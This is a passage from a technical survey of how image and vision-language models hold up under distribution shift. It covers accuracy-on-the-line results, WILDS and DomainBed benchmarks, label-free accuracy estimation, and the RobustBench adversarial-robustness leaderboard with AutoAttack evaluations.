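A model can gain effective robustness by becoming less accurate. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) points out that mixing a model's answers with random guesses lifts it above the line. If PNASNet guessed at random on half the images, it would score about 41.5 percent on the old test and 36 on the new one. The line predicts 30.4 on the new test, so it would have an effective robustness of nearly 6 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, *τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)*, which compares a modified model *f′* with the original *f*. This measure revealed the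 problem in a test where models had to stay correct across neighbouring video frames. Models trained to resist tiny adversarial changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate under the shift than an ordinary ResNet-50.

Few methods passed both checks. New architectures raised ordinary accuracy and moved models along the line, but not above it. Most of the 86 models with special robustness training gained nothing on new datasets of clear, unaltered pictures. Training on much more data was the main exception, but its benefits were small and inconsistent. A network trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points of effective robustness, while one trained on 300 million images from Google lost 0.2. On ImageNetV2, the best of these models lost 7.5 points of accuracy instead of the expected 8.6. For shifts like these,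 a good approach in 2020 would have been to forecast ordinary accuracy and use the line to predict accuracy on the new data.

### Where the line holds and where it fails

Miller and colleagues tested more than 3,000 trained models to see whether the line also appears on datasets other than ImageNet. Many of their tests start from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes. The table gives *R²*, the share of the variation in accuracy on the shifted data that the line accounts for on probit axes.

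| Original data | Shifted data | *R²* |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with simulated fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | Photographs from new cameras | 0.881 for models pretrained on ImageNet, 0.536 for the rest |
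| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

On CIFAR-10.2, even decades-old methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training images, fell on the same line as modern networks. Training a model for longer, or on anywhere from 1 to 80 percent of the data, only moved it along the line.

A short calculation suggests why. Miller and colleagues imagine two classes of data, each a round cloud of points with spread *σ*, centred at *μ* and *−μ*. The shift moves the first centre to *αμ + βΔ*, where *Δ* is a random direction (the other centre mirrors it), and changes the spread to *γσ*. A linear classifier with weights *θ*, scaled to length one, has accuracy *Φ(θ·μ/σ)* on the old data, and on the new data

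*Φ⁻¹(new) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(old) + (β/γσ) θ·Δ*

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed *θ*, so the last term is close to zero and all classifiers fall on the same line, with slope *α/γ*.

The calculation also shows when the line may not hold. An attacker who knows *θ* can choose the most damaging *Δ*, so ordinary accuracy need not predict accuracy under attack. Extra training data may contain information about *Δ* and lift a model above the line. The line may also not hold if the shift changes the shape of the clouds and not just their size. Miller and colleagues tested this last prediction on CIFAR-10. Noise that affects each pixel independently gave the *R²* of 0.44 in the table, while noise with the same statistical pattern as the images gave 0.93.

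Camelyon17, the tumour-detection dataset in WILDS, shows no clear linear relationship between accuracy on old and new data. Models that were 95 percent accurate at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50 percent, which is no better than guessing, to 95 percent at a new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. A developer choosing among these models by their accuracy at familiar hospitals would have had no warning that some were no better than guessing at the new one.

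Such failures are common in broader collections of tests. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues, in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, took networks pretrained on ImageNet, trained them further on new tasks, and compared more than 31,000 results across 172 pairs of datasets. On some pairs, accuracy under shift rose linearly with ordinary accuracy. On others, models with nearly identical ordinary accuracy differed widely under shift, every model failed, or the two accuracies showed no clear relationship. Wenzel and colleagues never found a pair where accuracy under shift fell as ordinary accuracy rose, and ordinary accuracy was still the best predictor they could compute from the original dataset alone. Accuracy on other shifted datasets for the same task predicted better. Results from several other hospitals are therefore likely to be more useful for forecasting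 performance at a new hospital than a more precise score on the original test.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Checking whether a shift follows the line normally requires labelled examples from the new setting. Baek and colleagues found a substitute in how often two models give the same answer, right or wrong. Their method has three steps:

1. For every pair of models, measure the rate of agreement on the old data and on the new data.
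2. Plot the pairs on probit axes and fit a line.
3. If the pairs lie close to the line, assume that accuracy follows the same line, and use it to convert each model's old accuracy into a prediction.

On ImageNetV2, the agreement line had a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274, close to the accuracy line's 0.946 and −0.309. The agreement line predicts an accuracy of 68.7 percent for ResNet-152, whose true accuracy is 67.0 percent. A refined version of the method, which also uses each model's own agreement rates, had an average error of 1.3 points on the satellite images and 2.1 on ImageNetV2. Its average error on CIFAR-10.2 was 3.9 points even though agreement there was almost perfectly linear, so linear agreement does not guarantee an accurate estimate.

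Both agreement and accuracy were scattered on Camelyon17 and the wildlife photographs, and the estimates were off by about 5 points on average. A user could at least have seen the scatter in agreement before collecting any labels. The method does not require a large set of separate models, because saved copies from different stages of a single training run gave usable estimates. It does require neural networks, because the agreement and accuracy lines had different slopes for older machine learning methods. Baek and colleagues have no full explanation of why the slopes match for neural networks.

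Models can also agree because they all make the same mistake. This can happen when they rely on a spurious cue, a feature that appears with the right answer in the training data but has no reliable connection to it. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a classifier trained on images of cows on grass and camels on sand, which learns to call any animal on grass a cow. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting accuracy without labels, reports that current methods fail on datasets with groups defined by strong spurious cues. On groups without such cues, five of the methods still ranked models reasonably well.

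### Why web-trained models rose above the line

CLIP can classify pictures from a list of class names without training on the benchmark, which is called zero-shot use. Miller and colleagues tested two public CLIP models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, and both were slightly above the line.

One explanation is that a model trained on a dataset learns quirks of that dataset that help on its original test set but not on a rebuilt one. A zero-shot model has not learned those quirks, so its two scores should be closer. Miller and colleagues tested this with ordinary ImageNet networks, which can sort CIFAR-10 pictures because ImageNet includes the same kinds of object. These networks were even further above the line than CLIP, so captions and web data are not necessary for the effect. The networks still did somewhat worse on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10, so part of the drop comes from harder pictures.

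Further training can undo the advantage. When Miller and colleagues trained the ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10, the networks became more accurate on both tests but returned to the usual line. The same happened with satellite images. On wildlife photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from the rest even after further training. Miller and colleagues suspect that ImageNet had taught the networks to handle many camera angles, which helps little with satellite images taken from directly overhead, but they did not test this.

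The other main explanation is that web data already contain pictures like the shifted ones. Experiments that removed images from CLIP's training data support this for pictures in the same style, but not for near-copies of the test images. Similarity appears to matter less once a model has also been trained on the task. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* found that similarity had only a limited effect on models that combined such training with web pretraining.

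Both explanations make CLIP's position on the chart hard to interpret. Effective robustness compares performance on familiar and unfamiliar data, but for a model trained on the web, neither test set is clearly familiar or unfamiliar. A model may lie above the line because its accuracy holds up well when the data change, because its training data included similar pictures, or because it lacks the usual advantage on the old test.

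### Misleading cues and hidden groups

Suppose one classifier recognises cows by shape and is right 85 percent of the time everywhere. Another relies on grass, which gives the right answer 95 percent of the time in the original data. If grass gives the right answer 90 percent of the time in the new photographs, the grass classifier scores higher on both tests and the line slopes upward. If that figure drops to 60 percent, the grass classifier scores lower on the new test and the line slopes downward. A test therefore reveals reliance on a cue only if the cue becomes much less reliable or reverses. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* derives this condition formally.

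In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) audited leading datasets for testing performance under shift and found that most still show a rising line. They argue that these datasets leave out the harmful changes in spurious cues that they are supposed to test, and suggest looking for natural disruptions, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations. Their criticism is strong for benchmarks meant to detect spurious cues. It is weaker for ImageNetV2, which had a different purpose, and a rising line may accurately describe many everyday shifts. Still, the fact that the line holds on popular benchmarks is weak evidence about the shifts those benchmarks omit.

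Even when a plot of models' accuracy on shifted data against their ordinary accuracy closely follows a rising line, the relation can be reversed for large groups of the shifted examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each one got right. They then used a search program to look for sets of these examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. The correlations below come from models not used in the search.

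| Dataset | Correlation on all shifted data | Correlation on the selected part | Size of the selected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 0.86 | −0.60 | 55,000 images, 77% |
| Wildlife photographs from a new location | 0.89 | −0.77 | 1,000 images, 16% |

In the X-ray data, the whole upward trend must come from the remaining quarter of the images. In PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the part where the trend reversed was only about 6 percent of the data.

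A search through tens of thousands of examples has a good chance of finding a negative correlation, so the controls matter. Random selections kept the positive correlation. Selecting the examples that models most often got wrong brought it close to zero without reversing it, which suggests that the search found more than hard or badly labelled pictures. It is less clear what the selected examples have in common. A group of lung-lining conditions appeared in 68 percent of the selected X-rays, modestly more than the 61 percent of all X-rays, and automatic descriptions of the other image sets were inconsistent. The results show that an average can hide reversals, but they don't show that a hospital would see these particular groups of patients.

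Vision-language models did not show the reversal, and their correlations on the selected examples ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because these models were not trained specifically on either the old or new data, and their web training data may have included both.

Wrong labels can distort the line too. If 10 percent of the labels in a shifted test set are wrong at random, a model with a true accuracy of 90 percent scores about 81 percent, and one with a true accuracy of 70 percent scores about 63. The models stay in the same order, but the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to about 18. Wrong labels in the training data are more dangerous. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) finds that they worsen the effect of spurious cues under standard training. When a model has to memorise mislabelled cows, training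 puts less pressure on it to stop using grass to identify cows.

### Ranking vision-language models when cues mislead

Choosing a model from a leaderboard makes sense if the ranking stays the same in the new setting. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, tested this on 18 open vision-language models using yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contains a fork. They ranked the models by their errors on randomly chosen objects, and again by how often each model reported absent objects that the scene suggested, such as a remote control in a living room. The rank correlation was −0.15, so the first ranking gave almost no information about the second.

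Their alternative predicts each model's error in the new setting without running it there:

*predicted error = source error + Σ (reliance on a cue × share of questions on which that cue misleads)*

Source error is the model's error on a labelled set of ordinary questions. Reliance on scene context is measured on 100 labelled images, each with an object erased and the objects that usually appear with it left in place. It is the model's error when asked whether the erased object is there, minus its error on questions about an unrelated absent object in the same images. A separate detector estimates how often scene context is misleading in the new setting.

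The formula shows that the better of two models can differ between settings. Suppose model A has a source error of 10 percent and a reliance of 0.5, and model B has 15 percent and 0.1. If the cue misleads on a share *d* of the questions in the new setting, their predicted errors are *0.10 + 0.5d* and *0.15 + 0.1d*. Model A has the lower predicted error when *d* is below one in eight, and model B does when *d* is higher. The forecast therefore depends on *d*, which can't be inferred from trends in benchmark scores.

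Mohammad and Younis registered their predictions before testing on new images where most questions were misleading. On two image collections, Objects365 and OpenImages, the model with the lowest source error was wrong 30.4 percent of the time, and the model chosen by their reliance score was wrong 18.8 percent of the time. On a third, COCO, the score brought no such improvement, contrary to their prediction. The method needs 650 to 1,200 labelled examples from the new setting to calibrate the detector once, however many models are compared. Choosing the most confident model requires no labels, but when text pasted onto a picture denied that a visible object was there, this rule chose models more than 40 points worse than the best one available. The reliance score stayed within 3 points of the best.

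## WILDS and shifts taken from real applications

ImageNet is convenient for studying robustness, but few people need a program that sorts images into its categories. The ten WILDS datasets come from tasks with practical uses, such as finding tumours and monitoring wildlife. Ordinary models did worse on unfamiliar data in all ten, and training methods designed for robustness seldom helped. Larger pretrained models have since raised the scores considerably, but the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data has narrowed only slightly on the satellite and wildlife datasets.

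### Choosing the datasets

Koh and colleagues, whose final paper appeared in 2021, built WILDS because most tests of distribution shift used changes that seldom occur in practice. Researchers recoloured handwritten digits, for example, or trained a model on cartoons and tested it on photographs. Koh's team worked with specialists who had collected data for their own fields, and accepted a dataset only if it met three conditions:

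- The shift occurs in a real use of the model.
- It substantially lowers the performance of ordinary models.
- Better training could plausibly close the gap, because the training data come from several domains and carry labels that identify them.

The table gives their results for ordinary training. The measures differ, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Task | What differs | Measure | Familiar data | Shifted data |
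|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species in camera-trap photographs | camera | macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Tumours in tissue slides | hospital | accuracy, % | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Genetic treatment of cells | experimental batch | accuracy, % | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| Biochemical properties of molecules | molecular structure | average precision, % | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| Wheat heads in field photographs | country | accuracy, % | 63.3 | 49.6 |
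| Toxic online comments | group mentioned | worst-group accuracy, % | 92.2 (average) | 56.0 |
| Land use in satellite images | year and region | worst-region accuracy, % | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Wealth in satellite images | country, urban or rural | correlation, worse of urban and rural | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Star ratings of product reviews | reviewer | 10th-percentile accuracy, % | 71.9 (average) | 53.8 |
| Code completion | code repository | accuracy on class and method names, % | 75.4 | 67.9 |

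Because of the second condition, these gaps are larger than a developer should expect from a typical shift. Koh and colleagues left out several real shifts, including some between reviewers and between years on Yelp, where accuracy fell only modestly. The team also examined other areas, including autonomous driving, without finding a suitable dataset, according to the Stanford AI Lab article that introduced WILDS. In New York police data on weapon searches, models did much worse for some racial groups and locations, but training specifically on those groups did not help. The gap therefore had a cause other than distribution shift, perhaps noisier data from biased policing.

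### Domain labels and the worst group

Each WILDS example has a domain label *d* along with its input *x* and correct answer *y*. For a wildlife photograph, *d* identifies the camera that took it. Training methods may use *d* to learn what stays the same across domains.

In the tumour and wildlife datasets, where the test domains are new, the score is an average. In the comment dataset, where every group appears in training, it is worst-group accuracy:

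*worst-group accuracy = min_d P_d(f(x) = y)*

Here *P_d(f(x) = y)* is the probability that model *f* is right on an example from group *d*.

The lowest of several scores is more sensitive to chance than their average. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60 percent in each of five regions, and the test has 500 images from each. Each regional score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the lowest of the five will average about 57.5 percent. Koh and colleagues reduced this problem in the comment data by tripling the test set and merging small groups, which left at least 500 toxic and 500 harmless comments for each of eight identities. The review data have too many users for the minimum to be reliable, so the score is the accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile.

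### Satellite images across time and region

The satellite dataset, FMoW-WILDS, combines both kinds of shift. The model classifies a colour image as one of 62 types of building or land use, such as a shopping mall or a road bridge. Koh and colleagues trained on 76,863 images from before 2013 and tested on 22,108 images from 2016 onwards. Both sets cover the same five regions, so only the years are new to the model.

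| Accuracy, % | Test images from the training years | Test images from 2016 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| All regions together | 59.7 | 53.0 |
| Africa | 69.1 | 32.3 |
| Americas | 61.4 | 55.7 |
| Asia | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| Europe | 58.4 | 55.6 |
| Oceania | 69.9 | 59.1 |

Average accuracy fell by 6.7 points, but accuracy in Africa fell by almost 37. The average moved so little because, judging from the regional scores, only about one test image in nine is African. Checking each region on images from the training years would not have revealed the problem either, since Africa was one of the two best regions on those images.

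A shortage of training images does not fully explain the drop, because Oceania also had few images and still had the highest accuracy. African images have a different mix of labels, with far fewer recreational facilities and many more single homes. Koh and colleagues suggest that building in Africa may also have changed more over the period. They checked whether a new satellite sensor was responsible, but accuracy declined gradually rather than dropping when the sensor came into use.

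The newer images might be harder, as the rebuilt ImageNet test set was. To check, the team trained another model on the same number of images, half of them from 2013 to 2018, and tested it on the same recent images. Its accuracy in the worst region was 48.6 percent, which recovered 16.3 of the 26 points by which worst-region accuracy had fallen between the two periods. The shift caused that part of the loss, and harder images may explain the rest.

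### Tumours and wildlife

Camelyon17-WILDS contains about 456,000 small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to predict whether the centre of each patch contains tumour. Koh and colleagues trained on three hospitals, used a fourth to choose settings and tested on the fifth. Accuracy fell from 93.2 to 70.3 percent, probably mainly because hospitals stain their slides differently. The patches come from only 50 slides, so tens of thousands of test patches from one hospital provide much less evidence than the same number of independent patches would. Standard training still gives similar results. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a newly trained model scored 96.6 percent at the training hospitals, and 78.7 and 67.3 percent at the other two.

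The wildlife dataset, iWildCam, has 203,029 photographs from 323 automatic cameras. Its measure, macro F1, averages a score for each species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. A species' score falls when the model misses it or mistakes something else for it. Photographs from new cameras have different backgrounds, lighting and angles, and a different mix of animals.

Recent models designed for such changes still make many errors. The model in *WildIng* (2026), which was trained partly on photographs from the Serengeti, scored 50.1 and 40.0 percent on two test sets from a different camera-trap collection.

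### Robust training against ordinary training

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all training examples and ignores their domain labels. Koh and colleagues compared it with three methods that use the labels:

- Group DRO minimises the error on whichever training domain currently has the highest error.
- CORAL penalises a model if its internal features have different averages or correlations in different domains.
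- IRM penalises features if the best final classifier to put on top of them differs between domains.

Ordinary training scored highest on eight of the ten datasets. On the wildlife dataset, CORAL was slightly ahead, at 32.8 against 31.0, while IRM scored only 15.1. The one clear success was on toxic comments, where Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0 to 70.0 percent. The worst group was a small part of that training data, so giving it more weight helped. CORAL and IRM also improved results on the comments, but only because the team's versions showed the model more examples from small groups.

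*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had already reported much the same result using DomainBed, a testbed of seven image datasets. The researchers held out one domain at a time, such as the cartoons in PACS, and trained on the others. In the first version, they compared ordinary training with eight alternatives, trying 20 random choices of settings for each method. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. With a larger network and standard image augmentation, ordinary training beat the best published result on all four datasets they compared, including PACS, where it scored 85.7 percent against 84.5. Some of the earlier progress may therefore have come from comparing new methods with weak baselines.

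The results also depended on how the researchers chose among the 20 settings. They tried three rules:

1. Choose the model with the best accuracy on held-back data from the training domains.
2. Leave out each training domain in turn, choose the settings that work best on the missing domain, and retrain on all of them.
3. Choose the model with the best accuracy on labelled data from the test domain.

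The third rule is unrealistic because a developer would not have those labels, but it gives an idea of what better selection might achieve. The table shows average accuracy for five of the nine methods. MMD, like CORAL, tries to make features similar across domains.

| Method | Training domains, % | Leave one domain out, % | Test domain, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
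| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

No method beat ordinary training by more than a point under any rule, but the ranking of methods depended on the rule. IRM was eighth of nine under the first rule and second under the third. This rise came almost entirely from Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset in which relying on a handwritten digit's colour improves accuracy in the training domains but reduces it in the test domain. With test-domain selection, IRM scored 70.2 percent on this dataset and ordinary training scored 58.5 percent. On the other six datasets, ordinary training was ahead of IRM by an average of 1.8 points.

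Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a robust training method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. The best rule may depend on the data. In DomainBed, choosing settings with held-back data from the training domains worked better than choosing them with a left-out domain. In WILDS, a validation set from separate domains, such as the fourth hospital, worked at least as well as one from the training domains. Koh and colleagues suggest the results may differ because WILDS has many more domains, while DomainBed's domains can be as different as cartoons and photographs.

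### Higher scores with similar gaps

A later update of WILDS added unlabelled data to eight datasets but left the labelled data and measures unchanged, so results from different years are comparable. In *Finetune like you pretrain*, Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) listed the leading results on wildlife photographs at the end of 2022 and added their own. Their method keeps training CLIP to match images to captions, which are made from the class names. Model Soups, another method on the list, averages the weights of more than 70 trained models.

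| Model | Familiar cameras, macro F1 | New cameras, macro F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original WILDS baseline | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| PNASNet, ordinary training | 52.8 | 38.5 | 14.3 |
| Large vision transformer, ordinary training | 55.8 | 41.4 | 14.4 |
| Model Soups | 57.6 | 43.3 | 14.3 |
| Goyal and colleagues | 59.9 | 46.0 | 13.9 |

The score on new cameras rose by 15 points, almost reaching the original score on familiar ones. But the score on familiar cameras also rose by nearly 13 points, so the gap shrank by only about two points. Most of the improvement came from models that were better at recognising animals on any camera, which is consistent with the linear trends on this dataset. A forecaster who extrapolated only the new-camera scores would correctly expect better wildlife monitoring, but could easily mistake it for progress in closing the gap between familiar and new cameras.

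Results from 2026 are similar. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) limited how far further training could change CLIP's internal features. On satellite images, their model averaged 69.2 percent for the familiar years and scored 42.8 percent in the worst region for the later years, a gap of 26.4 points. The 2021 baseline scored 59.7 and 32.3 percent, a gap of 27.4 points. On wildlife images, their model scored 49.6 and 38.1 percent. That gap of 11.5 points is smaller than in 2022, but the model is smaller than the record holder and less accurate on both sets.

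A model can lose very little accuracy under a shift and still be far too inaccurate to use. For example, CLIP without further training scored 20.4 percent on the familiar satellite images and 18.7 percent on later images from the region where it did worst.

Some specialised methods have helped greatly with one kind of shift and hardly at all with another. *Model-based domain generalization* learns how images vary between domains and trains a classifier to ignore that variation. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), this method beat the best competing methods by more than 20 points on the tumour data but by only about one on the satellite images. A likely reason is that software can imitate differences in staining much more easily than differences in how people build.

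### Unfamiliar objects for vision-language models

WILDS can test models on a hospital or camera that is new to them because its designers control the training data. Nobody outside the companies that make large vision-language models knows exactly what those models were trained on, so *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to guess what will be unfamiliar. Both models scored how well the names of labelled objects in everyday and street photographs matched their images. A model flagged an object if the score was below a threshold or if another name matched better. Objects flagged by only one model became the "simple" unfamiliar cases, and objects flagged by both became the "hard" ones. People then checked samples.

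The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no items, 22,000 simple and 18,000 hard. Each object has two questions, whether the image contains it and whether the image does *not* contain it, so a model that always answers yes scores 50 percent.

| Accuracy, % | Familiar | Simple | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 |
| Gemini | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4 | 64.7 | 68.7 |
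| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7 | 72.4 | 58.5 |

All ten models tested scored between 58 and 69 percent on the hard cases. GPT-4o's recall, the share it got right of the questions whose answer was yes, fell from 95.7 to 71.0 percent. Lin and colleagues point out that a self-driving car with low recall would miss pedestrians. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on hard cases to 73.5 percent but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy to 78.1 percent even on familiar cases.

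The models also had to count objects and compare the counts. GPT-4o correctly judged whether an object was present in 94.8 percent of familiar cases and 76.4 percent of hard ones. Its accuracy fell from 48.3 to 36.0 percent for counting and from 30.8 to 24.4 percent for comparisons. Each of the three scores fell by about a fifth to a quarter, so unfamiliar objects did not hurt reasoning much more than recognition, although counting and comparing were already difficult with familiar objects.

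These objects are probably not all unfamiliar in the way a new hospital is. The benchmark's definition includes objects that are incidental to the scene, such as a cup at the edge of a street photograph. A model may have seen millions of cups and still overlook that one. Lin and colleagues found little overlap between such image-object pairs and the training data of open models, and replacing the two scoring models changed accuracy by at most about two points. The selection is therefore stable, but the benchmark still uses one group of models to select cases for testing another. As with ImageNet-A, some of the drop may come from selecting difficult images. The tested models are a generation or more behind current ones, so their scores do not show what today's best systems can do.

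### What the separate scores reveal and leave out

A suite like WILDS is useful to a safety researcher mainly because it shows where errors fall. A comment filter that is 92.2 percent accurate overall but 56.0 percent accurate for the worst group could silence many harmless comments about one minority. The satellite results also show that a group's past accuracy may not hold once something else changes. A useful forecast would therefore predict the score for each important group under the expected combination of shifts, along with the average.

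These scores cover only groups that someone thought to label, so they can miss other reversals, as in the chest X-ray data. WILDS also does not test models against an attacker, and its accuracy scores count a missed tumour and a false alarm equally. Some important shifts are missing because suitable data are hard to obtain. Koh and colleagues mention privacy laws that limit access to medical data, and commercial speech recognition systems that make more errors for Black speakers but whose training data are not public. In medicine, the right answer can change when doctors redefine a diagnosis or adopt a new procedure, and a model may be unable to learn the new rule from past examples.

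## RobustBench and a forecast of where progress stops

Unlike the benchmarks described so far, RobustBench includes an attacker, a program that searches for a small change to each test image that will make the model fail. The best score on its main task rose from 44 percent in 2018 to 74 percent in 2024, and a scaling law published in 2024 predicts that progress will stop near 90 percent.

### Small changes to every pixel

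The main task uses the CIFAR-10 test set, which has 10,000 colour pictures in ten classes such as horse and truck. Each picture is 32 pixels square, and each pixel has three brightness values from 0 to 255. The attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8, about 3 percent of the range, which is usually hard to see. Researchers rescale the values to between 0 and 1 and write the limit as *‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255*, where *δ* is the list of changes and *‖δ‖∞* is the size of the largest one. The attacker also knows everything about the model, including its weights.

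Nobody can measure robust accuracy on this task exactly, because there are too many permitted changes to check. Each picture has 3,072 values, and each value can take 17 whole-number settings, so there are about 10^3780 versions of the picture. Researchers instead run an attack program and count the pictures that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, since a better attack might fool the model on more pictures.

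### Training on attacked images

The most successful defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from images that a program has just attacked. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write its objective as

*min_θ E[ max_(δ∈S) L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]*

Here *f_θ* is the model with weights *θ*, *x* is an image, *y* is its label, and *S* is the set of permitted changes. The loss *L* grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner *max* is the highest loss an attacker can cause on one image with a permitted change. *E* averages that loss over all images, and the outer *min* adjusts the weights to make the average as small as possible.

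Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the attacker's part. It starts from a random small change and calculates, for each brightness value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. It moves every value by 2/255 in the direction that increases the loss, trims any change beyond 8/255 back to that limit, and repeats. Bartoldson and colleagues used ten such steps for every training image, which made each round of training take about nine times as much computation as usual.

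The defence also lowers accuracy on unattacked pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 98 defended models on this leaderboard with undefended ones. 41 of them could be matched with a published score for an undefended model of exactly the same architecture, and these were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate than their undefended counterparts. The ten most robust models averaged 93.65 percent, while the best undefended model scored 99.5 percent, so the robust models made on average almost 13 times as many mistakes.

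### Why the field needed a standard attack

For years, researchers tested their own defences, often with attacks that were too weak. A common problem was the loss function used in PGD. If a model gives the right class a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero and the attack makes no progress. Multiplying all of a model's output scores by 1,000 could cause this without changing any of its decisions.

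Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, replaced the usual loss with a ratio. With *z_y* the score of the right class, *z_r* the score of its strongest rival, and *z_1* and *z_3* the highest and third-highest scores overall, the new loss is

*−(z_y − z_r) / (z_1 − z_3)*

Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, so a model can't appear robust just because its scores are large. On one defended model with an ordinary accuracy of 81.30 percent, an attack using the usual loss lowered accuracy only to 79.67 percent, while an attack using the ratio lowered it to 41.16 percent.

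Their test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- PGD with automatic step sizes and the usual loss
- the same procedure with the ratio loss
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and looks only at the model's output scores, not its gradients

A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models, and all but one scored lower than originally reported, 13 of them by more than 10 points. The table shows some of these models that are now on the leaderboard.

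| Defence | Robust accuracy in the original paper, % | Under AutoAttack, % |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7 | 36.45 |
| Feature scattering | 60.6 | 36.64 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6 | 29.35 |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4 | 18.50 |
| Restricted hidden space | 32.32 | 0.28 |
| Standard adversarial training (2018) | 47.04 | 44.04 |

By the end of 2019, the highest published claim of robust accuracy had risen from 47 to almost 69 percent in under two years. But the model behind that jump was less robust than the 2018 baseline, and no model on the leaderboard actually passed 68.7 percent until 2023. A forecast fitted to the published claims would have gotten both the record and the rate of progress wrong.

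*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) built a public leaderboard around AutoAttack. It excludes models that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation procedure while classifying, because these features tend to obstruct attacks without making the model much more robust. Even so, AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, the accuracy of the k-winners-take-all model fell from 18.50 to 7.40 percent. The software now prints a warning when Square Attack succeeds on many pictures that the gradient-based attacks missed, and the leaderboard ranks models by the lowest accuracy any known attack has produced.

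The ranking rule still affects which model ranks first. MeanSparse, an addition to already trained models, raised the 2024 record holder's AutoAttack score from 73.71 to 75.28 percent. An attack designed for MeanSparse lowered that to 73.10 percent, slightly below the score without it. Bunzel, who uses the AutoAttack column, lists MeanSparse as the most robust model, while RobustBench ranks it second.

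### Six years of records

These are the record scores on the leaderboard, counting the strongest known attack on each model:

| Date | Robust accuracy, % | Ordinary accuracy, % | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04 | 87.14 | adversarial training with PGD |
| 2019 | 59.53 | 89.69 | extra unlabelled images |
| October 2020 | 65.87 | 91.10 | larger network, better settings |
| March 2021 | 66.56 | 92.23 | better data augmentation |
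| 2023 | 71.07 | 93.27 | 50 million generated images, modified network |
| 2024 | 73.71 | 93.68 | 300 million generated images |

Much of the improvement came from extra training data. In the October 2020 work, the same network design scored 57.14 percent without extra images and 65.87 percent with them. Later teams produced the extra images with generative models. The best entries still use forms of adversarial training.

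The 2024 model still held first place in April 2026. This is partly because of a lack of new entries: Bunzel's count, published in July 2026, contains no model from after 2024. At least one higher score exists outside the leaderboard. In a 2025 conference paper, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97 percent under AutoAttack and 95.76 percent on unattacked pictures. They report a gain of 3.9 points over the 2023 record of 71.07 percent, but the gain over the 2024 record is 1.3 points. Their robustness score is also based on AutoAttack alone.

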